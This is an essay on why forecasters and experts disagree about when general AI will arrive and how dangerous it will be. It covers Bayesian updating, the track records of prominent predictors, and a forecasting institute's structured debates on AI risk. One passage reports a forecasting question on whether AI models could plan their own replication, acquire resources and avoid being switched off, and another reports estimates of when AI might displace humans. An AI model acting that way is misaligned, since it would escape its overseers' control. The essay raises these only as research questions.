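A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing the evidence. Two people have a common prior if they would agree about everything whenever they had the same information. An opinion is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose a programmer gives a 70% chance that general AI is near, an economist gives 10%, and both numbers are common knowledge. Aumann's proof shows that they can't have a common prior. We can divide all the possibilities consistent with their common knowledge into groups according to what the programmer might have learned. Her probability is 70% in every group, so the average over all the possibilities is 70%. If we instead divide the same possibilities according to what the economist might have learned, the average is 10%. With a common prior there is only one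 average, so the two numbers would have to be equal.

People with a common prior should therefore be able to talk their way to agreement. Each hears the other's number, works out what the other must have seen, and announces a revised number. Aaronson showed in 2005 that this needn't take many rounds. To agree within ε, with a chance of failure no greater than δ, two people need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, whatever the subject. Agreement within ten percentage points, nine times out of ten, takes something like a thousand messages, which some people on X manage in a month. (Working out the right content for each message could take much longer.)

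Kokotajlo and Erdil have told each other their probabilities in public and still differ. Private evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Aumann's theorem applies even when people know different things. They more likely lack a common prior. Someone who starts from the growth of computing power will begin with different probabilities from someone who starts from the decades factories took to adopt electricity, and no theorem establishes which starting point is right.

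Aumann also assumes that each person trusts the other to reason correctly, and that trust is often missing in this dispute. LeCun told Forlini that believers in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members in AI safety, suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions. If he thinks a colleague's forecast of 70% comes from paranoia, he has no reason to treat it as evidence about AI.

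Blackwell and Dubins don't assume a common prior, so their theorem looks more useful here. But it describes what happens as the shared data grow without end, and it gives no date by which views must converge. Years without general AI change beliefs slowly, as the arithmetic of yearly hazards showed. The condition about ruling things out is also strict, because it covers endless runs of data as well as finite ones. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is certain that the figure is 51%. Neither rules out any finite run of tosses. Over an endless run, though, each gives zero probability to the frequency the other expects, so they will still be predicting 50% and 51% after a billion tosses. Narayanan and Kapoor may differ from Kokotajlo in a similar way, since they write in AI as Normal Technology that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible,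 depending on the definition.

Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees agreement only about what people will observe. Two people could come to make the same predictions about every future test score and still disagree about whether the machine understands anything.

### The same proof, two conclusions

Now suppose an AI proves a famous theorem. The programmer thinks this had an 80% chance of happening if general AI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. The economist puts the chances at 60% and 50%. He reasons that a computer can check every step of a proof, so a system without much general ability can make many attempts and keep whatever works.

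The programmer starts with odds of 7 to 3, multiplies them by 4, and gets 28 to 3, or about 90%. The economist starts with odds of 1 to 9, multiplies them by 1.2, and gets 1.2 to 9, or about 12%. Both followed the rules of probability and moved in the same direction, yet the gap between them grew from 60 percentage points before the proof to about 79 after it.

| | Before | After one proof | After five independent results of the same kind |
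|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer (ratio 4) | 70% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Economist (ratio 1.2) | 10% | 12% | 22% |
| Economist, if he accepted a ratio of 4 | 10% | 31% | 99% |

If the economist accepted the programmer's likelihood ratio, five such results would nearly close the gap between them, despite their very different priors. So their lasting disagreement is about how strongly a proof supports the view that general AI is near. Experience is a poor guide to that, because we have only one unfinished history, and we would need many, some with general AI near and some without, to learn how often machines prove famous theorems in each case.

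If the economist is right that machine checking made the proof possible, however, AI should do much worse where nothing can check its answers. Suppose he gives a major AI discovery in such a field a 40% chance if general AI is near and 5% if it isn't. If the discovery then happens, his odds that general AI is near rise from 1.2:9 to 9.6:9, or about 52%. He can discount the theorem only if he accepts that such a discovery would be strong evidence. He also needs to have believed in that 50% before the proof. If he would have said 5% the year before, he has changed his standard since seeing the result.

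### Side assumptions

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and many other things. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951 and argued that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of their other beliefs.

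A forecast of general AI likewise combines a central belief with other assumptions. The short-timeline camp's central belief is that more computing power and better training will carry present systems as far as automating AI research. To put a date on this, a forecaster must also make assumptions about the supply of chips, the patience of investors, the law, and whether benchmarks measure what matters. If the date passes without the predicted result, the forecaster can blame any of these assumptions and keep the central belief. The long-timeline camp's central belief, at least in LeCun's and Marcus's version, is that present systems lack something that more of the same training won't supply. To predict that a system will fail at a particular task, a sceptic must also assume that the task requires whatever is missing. If a system then succeeds, the sceptic can drop that assumption and still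 believe that present systems lack something.

Defending a theory against contrary evidence by changing another assumption isn't always a mistake. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted, so the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was responsible and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. Mercury was straying too, and in 1859 Le Verrier defended Newton's theory the same way, by proposing another planet, later called Vulcan. Nobody could find it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

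The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good rescues from bad ones. He thought every research programme has a "hard core" that its members won't give up and a "protective belt" of side assumptions that they adjust. The programme is progressing if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away each failure after it happens.

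#### What experts say when they are wrong

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven defences that experts used when their predictions failed. Tetlock, a psychologist who is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, began collecting checkable predictions from experts in the 1980s. He had noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* The book reported that the experts did barely better than random guessing. The examples in this table are invented to show how each camp could use the defences.

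| Defence | Someone who expected too much of AI | Someone who expected too little |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast weren't met | "I assumed that no government would step in" | "I meant language models alone, and this one had a proof checker" |
| Something from outside interfered | "A trade war held up the chips" | "Nobody could have foreseen that much investment" |
| It nearly went the other way | "It wrote 85% of the code, and I had said 90%" | "Without one gifted mathematician, it would have failed" |
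| Only the timing was off | "2027, then, not 2025" | "The wall is still there, a bit further on" |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Research doesn't keep to a timetable" | "Breakthroughs come out of nowhere" |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn too early than too late" | "Better to doubt too much than feed a bubble" |
| Something unlikely happened | "I said 60%, and the other 40% came up" | "I said 4%, and the 4% came up" |

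Any of these defences can be true. Tetlock was suspicious because experts whose predictions failed often explained that they had almost been right, while those whose predictions succeeded seldom mentioned that they had almost been wrong.

The timing defence is the most common one in the short-timeline camp, and Musk sometimes relies on it without stating it. He had forecast AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. After that failed, he said on 31 August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complains that Musk had essentially just pushed the date back without saying so. That is mostly fair, but Musk also changed the claim. The new forecast leaves out physical work and sets a higher bar for digital work, so he could say that it doesn't repeat the old one.

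### Ten years of argument about deep learning

The longest-running version of the dispute is about whether deep learning, and lately language models, can reach general ability. The sides weren't clearly divided at first. In 2016, when Hinton was telling hospitals to stop training radiologists, LeCun also worked on deep learning and believed in it. That December he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning to predict things without human labels was most of the cake and the other methods were only the icing and the cherry. Language models now learn mainly by predicting the next word, so he was right about the method, but he has spent much of the time since then arguing that words are the wrong thing to predict.

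In 2017 Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors, and suggested starting again. By November 2020 he believed that deep learning would be able to do everything once there had been quite a few conceptual breakthroughs. Today's systems still use backpropagation, so his 2017 worry has not held up so far. His 2020 claim is hard to test, because he set no date and almost any advance could count as one of the breakthroughs.

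Marcus made his main prediction in January 2018, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He listed ten problems with deep learning and argued that it would need other techniques to reach general AI, especially the explicit manipulation of symbols, but he didn't call for abandoning it.

Some of the believers made predictions that were easier to check. In February 2019 Alexander looked at GPT-2, a language model that could barely count to five, and predicted that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would learn to add numbers in the thousands. GPT-3, a much larger model of the same design, came out in 2020. It could add two-digit numbers without error and got about a quarter of four-digit sums right. The mathematician Häggström (2026) recalls Alexander's post in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* because it also imagined a program like GPT-2, with nearly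 unlimited resources, facing the open problem of P versus NP. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a story about the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and its predictions about society mostly wrong in direction, and say that he conceded the second point.

#### LeCun's "never"

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. LeCun explains such successes by saying that the systems replay what people have already written, and one correct answer can't refute that. But in Seoul this October he made a much weaker claim than he had in 2022, saying that language models don't *reliably* understand physical laws.

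In 2023 LeCun added a mathematical argument. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, and errors are never corrected, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and an answer of 10,000 tokens, the probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that models of this type were doomed.

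The formula is right if errors are never corrected. Suppose instead that the system catches and repairs 999 of every 1,000 errors. The effective error rate falls to one in a million, and the answer has a 99% chance of being correct. Models that check their own work, or have a program to check it, can do this to some extent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge runs to more than 250,000 pages. LeCun now makes a sensible exception for mathematics and software, where checking is easy, but the 2023 formula did not allow for it.

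#### Marcus's wall

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT appeared that November and GPT-4 the following March, and critics have quoted the title against him since. He answers that the wall he meant was reliability. Models still made things up and reasoned badly, as he had said they would.

Marcus kept making the prediction. He told Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Before GPT-5 came out, he wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* that scaling had run out, "like I said it would". In February 2025, he argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment.

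The word "pure" in that last claim gives Marcus a fair defence. Much of the recent acceleration came from reasoning models, often with the help of other software, and Kokotajlo himself had cited slower gains from pretraining as a reason for a later date. This gives some support to Marcus's view that making models bigger wasn't enough. But it is hard to read "hitting a wall" in the title as anything other than a claim that progress would stall, and anyone who read it that way was badly misled.

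When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, both sides could claim the result. The model scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 99% with a different software connection. While playing, it wrote compact symbolic notes about the state of the game and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it impressive and "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. A believer in deep learning would reply that a trained network produced the symbols without being given them. The 2018 paper doesn't settle this, because Marcus said that deep learning must have other techniques added to it but not whether a network that learns to use symbols on its own would count as such an addition.

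#### Schmidt's year

In a July 2025 interview, Eric Schmidt said it was likely that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge "in the next one year", and world-class AI programmers within one or two. According to the Singju Post's transcript, *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025), he reasoned that mathematics and programming use a smaller language than ordinary speech. They also need no sensors or real-world data, he argued, so a system can keep practising as long as it has electricity. Todd reports that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy".

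Schmidt's year ended on 17 July 2026. Two days later, an AI model resolved a problem open since 1939, and others had verified the result by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. OpenAI's hundreds of results followed in October and the Riemann hypothesis in November. "World-class mathematician" is a vague threshold, but Schmidt's forecast was about as accurate as anyone could expect, and Marcus was wrong. Marcus had also been wrong in September 2024, when, as Häggström notes, he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis.

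As Marcus points out, he correctly predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. His reasoning was close to Schmidt's, since both saw that a machine can practise mathematics without interacting with the physical world. Schmidt concluded that success would come soon, while Marcus concluded that it wouldn't spread to other fields. The events of 2026 have confirmed Schmidt's conclusion but haven't yet tested Marcus's very severely.

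#### The sceptics' case now

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it should change few minds about general AI. Alpöge, an exceptionally gifted mathematician who also knows AI, guided Claude for months, which would have been unnecessary if general AI had arrived. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on its library, mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics. Hundreds or even thousands of people spent years translating it into a form Lean can read. Biology, business and robotics have no such library, and no program that can immediately check whether an answer is right.

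He adds that the proof has so far given mathematicians no new technique or concept, and compares it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Many people wrote that this astonishing feat of brute force would change the world, but it led to very little outside chess.

According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), people and animals learn how the physical world behaves by watching it, while language models are good at sequences of symbols. A teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours of practice, but self-driving cars have taken engineers decades and enormous amounts of data. LeCun takes this as a sign that present methods lack something basic.

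Together these arguments make a strong position. Someone who accepted both would have expected roughly what happened in 2026, when systems produced impressive results in mathematics and code but still made things up elsewhere. The position explains both the successes and the failures, and an important part of it was on record two years in advance, so it counts as progress by Lakatos's standard. Even Schmidt, who thinks AI will have "specialized savants" in every field within five years, says the real question is whether they will combine into something more general.

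Still, the need for Alpöge shows only that general AI hasn't arrived, which few people in the short-timeline camp dispute. The disagreement is about how near it is. The comparison with Deep Blue is also loose, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that people also use to write software and answer letters. The comparison suits Lean and mathlib better, and we can't tell from one proof how much of the work each part did. OpenAI disclosed neither the failure rate behind its October results nor whether its model had gone back and forth with Lean, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*.

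The more serious reply is that the point about checking supports short timelines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Yudkowsky also says that proving the Riemann hypothesis was the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI that people had named most often. One of them was Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, who said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it. If AI research is mostly checkable, Marcus's distinction leaves room for rapid progress in the field that matters most to the short-timeline camp. But AI research may be more like medicine if it depends on judging which results are important, with experiments that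 take weeks and cost millions.

Häggström thinks most ways of avoiding Yudkowsky's conclusion are "cope", including the suggestion that the problem was easier than expected. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, grants that it may have been, but adds that radically better AI methods might also be easier to find than expected. Häggström says the proof surprised most people, himself included. Days before it, the Metaculus estimate for a solution was 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Because neither camp expected the result, it favours one over the other much less than its fame suggests.

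### Money, reputation and who joins the field

Each camp can also attribute the other's errors to motives. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Marcus says that Musk's forecasts keep missing in the direction that raises his share price. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun reportedly raised $1 billion for a company whose approach will be worth most if language models are a dead end, and Marcus ended his post about the end of scaling by looking for investors in alternatives.

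Financial interest is a poor explanation for which side these experts take. LeCun argued against relying on language models while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. Marcus published his doubts years before the AI boom. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Financial motives are harder to rule out for the heads of companies, because their forecasts have grown along with their need for capital.

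The warnings about danger are probably sincere on the whole, though sincere people can still be wrong about dates. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at three leading AI companies have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear what their work could lead to. LeCun calls the warnings from Amodei and Altman the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which somewhat weakens the idea that they are marketing.

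Selection can separate the camps without anyone being dishonest. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 graduates think general AI is near and 800 don't. If 30% of the believers and 3% of the others go to work on it, the field gains 60 believers and 24 doubters. About 71% of the newcomers then think general AI is near, compared with 20% of the graduates, though nobody has changed their mind. Most of them will then work mainly with people who agree with them. Critics are probably selected in a similar way, since people who enjoy reading that AI is overrated subscribe to newsletters on that theme.

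Reputation has more to do with how slowly people concede. The economist Tyler Cowen has called Marcus "always wrong", and Marcus replied that every one of his 25 predictions for 2025 seemed to be on track. After a few years of such exchanges, anyone who admits an error gives opponents something to quote against them. Cowen and another economist, Robin Hanson, once argued from Aumann's theorem that most lasting disagreements aren't honest, because people who cared only about the truth would give more weight to one another's opinions. Tetlock's later work with Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes gives this some support. They found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, so people do seem to moderate their views when they are judged on accuracy.

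But the programmer and the economist had no money at stake and no reputations to defend, and their views still moved further apart after a single proof. Such motives intensify the dispute and make concessions rarer, but most of the disagreement would probably remain without them.

### Why a middle position is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor say that many people have looked for a position between theirs and that of *AI 2027*, but that finding one is surprisingly hard. They describe each side as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary, methods, predictions and perhaps values support one another, so combining parts of both may produce an inconsistent view. They conclude that if they are wrong, their whole worldview is probably wrong.

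The two sides don't even agree about which questions are central to their dispute. The AI Futures Project forecasters call the disagreement "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor consider self-improvement barely worth discussing, because it wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the machine, such as the cost of experimenting on people.

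The two camps also read the same numbers differently. One study found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this came to between 0.5 and 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. To show why they expect caution, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Their opponents cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most careful users, while their opponents are looking at the most eager. If AI companies are the users that matter most, as the AI Futures Project believes, eager users are the better guide to the next few years. Hospitals and courts are still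 a better guide to when most people's work will change.

Both sides even use the same example, a teenager who learns to drive in twenty hours. LeCun uses it to show what AI lacks, while the AI Futures Project uses it to show that no law of nature makes learning to drive slow, so future systems might learn just as quickly or faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Alexander, who helped write the reply, answered that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to perfect either skill. This argument baffled Narayanan and Kapoor. By human ability they mean what people can do with training and tools, including AI, so their claim was never about the limits of the brain that evolved on the savanna.

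They may be exaggerating how hard it is to hold a middle position. The same essay says that their arguments about the economy and their arguments about safety hardly overlap, so a person can consistently accept one set and reject the other. A reader can also be unsure which worldview is right without blending them. Someone who gives each a 50% chance expects either a fast transformation or a slow one, and the average of the two dates may fall in a year that is unlikely under either worldview. Erdil's forecast is a little like this, since it combines a possible early explosion with a much later median.

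Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. They prefer moderated conversations, and had held eight to ten in the previous year. The participants talk in private and edit the recording before anyone else hears it, so both sides can ask each other stupid questions.

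## Structured debate between people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice held moderated discussions between people who disagree about the dangers of AI. Both times, most participants ended with roughly the same forecasts they started with.

The first attempt was part of the 2022 tournament, which rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much in four months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

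*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several critics who thought the tournament had been a poor test of persuasion. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he came unprepared to argue that AI was underhyped, because he had forgotten that smart people thought otherwise.

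### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

To address these complaints, the institute designed a second study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 with eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. To find them, it first sought recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funded the study.

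The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rather than when general AI would arrive. The groups agreed that something close to general AI would probably arrive by 2100: the median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The study still matters for forecasts of general AI because its participants faced the same difficulty. They were well informed, but the outcome was decades away and nobody could check an answer in the meantime. Much of their dispute also turned out to be about timing.

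The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and could question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

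The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the debate, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Converted to odds, the concerned group's forecast was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

Even that overstates the debate's effect. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were paying attention. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, the median rose slightly, toward the concerned group's forecasts, while the mean moved away from them, falling from 0.54% to 0.46%.

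The team later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle that includes the phrase "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

### How much a crux is worth

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The institute ranked the best of them by two measures. The value of information is how much a person should expect to learn from the answer, and the value of discrimination is how much two people should expect the answer to reduce their disagreement.

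Both measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the right probability is p and someone announces q, it gives the expected loss under a logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters with the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened:

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a person now gives the main event a probability of u and the crux a probability of c. If the crux happens, u will become u₁, and if it doesn't, u will become u₀. Then

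value of information = c × KL(u₁‖u) + (1 − c) × KL(u₀‖u).

Participants had to state only u, c and u₁. The institute calculated u₀ from the rule that a person's present probability must equal the average of their two possible future probabilities, weighted by the chance of each. It also divided each result by the most that the person could learn from any question, which is the amount they would learn by finding out for certain whether the main event will happen.

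For two people with probabilities p and q, the measure of disagreement adds the divergence in both directions, which simplifies to

D = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q).

The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected after the crux is settled:

value of discrimination = D now − [w × D if the crux happens + (1 − w) × D if it doesn't].

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. The institute calculates it from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should expect to disagree less.

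Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw measure gives the second rise a value nearly nine times as large. Dividing by the oracle's value reverses the order, making the first rise 4.9% of the maximum and the second 0.8%. The percentages of the maximum are therefore better for comparing the two groups.

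#### An engineer and a historian

Suppose an engineer puts the chance of general AI by 2040 at 60% and a historian puts it at 10%. They consider two possible cruxes. Crux A is whether, by the end of 2028, AI systems will run all of a company's AI research for three months without human direction. Crux B is whether, by the end of 2028, most of the forecasters the engineer admires will have moved their median dates past 2040.

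| | Engineer | Historian |
|---|---|---|
| General AI by 2040, now | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that A happens | 50% | 10% |
| General AI by 2040 if A happens | 80% | 46% |
| General AI by 2040 if A doesn't happen | 40% | 6% |
| Value of A to this person (share of maximum) | 0.037 (13%) | 0.023 (16%) |
| Chance that B happens | 20% | 20% |
| General AI by 2040 if B happens | 20% | 10% |
| General AI by 2040 if B doesn't happen | 70% | 10% |
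| Value of B to this person (share of maximum) | 0.037 (13%) | 0 |

With base-10 logarithms, their disagreement now is 0.5 × (0.176 + 0.954), or about 0.565. For crux A, the engineer's odds are 1 to 1 and the historian's are 1 to 9. The geometric mean is 1 to 3, so w is 25%. Their disagreement would be 0.228 if A happened and 0.346 if it didn't, for a weighted average of 0.317. Crux A should therefore remove about 44% of their disagreement. The gap would shrink from 50 to 34 percentage points whichever way A turned out.

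Crux B is as useful to the engineer as crux A, but it should increase the disagreement between the engineer and the historian by about 14%. The historian doesn't care what those forecasters think, and the forecasters most likely won't change their minds, which would make the engineer more confident.

The engineer and the historian give crux B the same probability, so resolving it couldn't have narrowed the gap between their forecasts on average, however they planned to update. Each person's possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely that person thinks each answer is, must average out to their present forecast. If both people use the same weights, the average future gap equals the present one, or exceeds it if an answer could reverse whose forecast is higher. So two people can expect a question to bring them closer only if they assign different probabilities to its answers.

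### The cruxes they found

No real crux came close to 44%. The one that reduced disagreement for the most pairs was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Some version of this question was the best crux that would be settled by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

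Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of a pair with a typical benefit, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If METR didn't find them, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. With a compromise probability of 22% for a positive finding, the expected reduction in disagreement is 5.35%.

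The report converts this to 1.22 percentage points by taking 5.35% of 22.7. But the 5.35% refers to the logarithmic measure, and averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. Yael should expect no reduction, because with Yael's 31.5% for the crux, the average gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it falls by 1.8 points. So they can expect to converge only to the extent that Yael is wrong about what METR will find.

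This also means the groups would not meet in the middle. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if METR finds nothing by 2030. The sceptics would react strongly to a positive finding, raising their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought such a finding very unlikely.

For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by then, though this would give them only 1.15% of the information an oracle could. The concerned group would learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, which would give them 2.43%. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the question about alignment researchers,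 and, like crux B, it was expected to widen the gap, by about 10% for the typical pair. People probably expected to learn most from their own side because they assumed that those they trust would change their minds only for good reasons.

Several popular topics of public debate had no informational value for the median member of either group. These included whether American economic growth would average 4% or more up to 2030, and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

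One of the lesser cruxes seems to have been settled already. It was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium problems. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium problem, and Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed a proof of it with several checking programs the day after the proof was released. A panel would still have to rule that AI supplied the key pieces. The median sceptic had given a solution by AI a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the result favours the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1. Neither group had expected a solution to matter. The sceptics said it would put their forecast at 0.12%, and the concerned group said 20%, slightly below what they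 would have said without one.

We shouldn't rely too heavily on the rankings. Participants gave most of these answers in ten minutes, and some answers changed a great deal with more thought. The concerned group first said that two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise their estimate to 37%. Given about an hour, they said such disasters would lower it to 17%, perhaps because survivors would take the danger seriously. Most of the group didn't expect new policies to change their forecasts much, but three later lowered their forecasts partly because of the political response to AI. With eleven people in each group, chance could also reorder much of the list.

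### Closer over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about the next thousand years and about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse: human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
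| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up, because each figure is a separate median.)

The groups nearly agree about the risk over the whole period. The concerned participants expect that if things go badly, they will do so this century, while the sceptics spread the danger over the next ten centuries. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing. The institute also asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never".

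That is a gap of 405 years between people who agree that AI will probably surpass humans at most cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics said that a long tail of important tasks might still need humans, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would take longer to master physical skills than mental ones. They also thought society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. If someone forecasts general AI by 2100, we therefore still know very little about what they expect to follow.

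The agreement over a thousand years is less impressive than it looks in the table, because almost anything could happen by 3023, and someone with no idea might well say 30% or 40%. Several participants called their long-range forecasts extremely speculative.

### Why so few people moved

The critics' first explanation was that people hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. The second study makes this less likely. In a final survey, both groups could list the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group and barely changed their views. Summarising an argument may still be easier than seeing why anyone finds it convincing. To test whether time is the obstacle, the institute could randomly assign pairs to spend 10, 50 or 200 hours together. If it is, the pairs with 200 hours should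 end up agreeing much more closely.

The participants may also have been unusual. The institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, so only a few began with a forecast between 1% and 10%. A group with more people in that range might have agreed more easily. But the institute also chose people for being collaborative, which should have made agreement more likely than in arguments on the internet. Repeating the exercise with randomly chosen forecasters and AI researchers would show how much the choice of participants mattered.

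Rosenberg and colleagues also describe differences of outlook that go well beyond AI. The sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out, while the concerned participants tended to think that many things must go right for humanity to survive alongside something smarter. Multiplying the chances of many steps gives a small probability, so each side's answer depends heavily on whether it treats extinction or survival as the outcome that requires many steps. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

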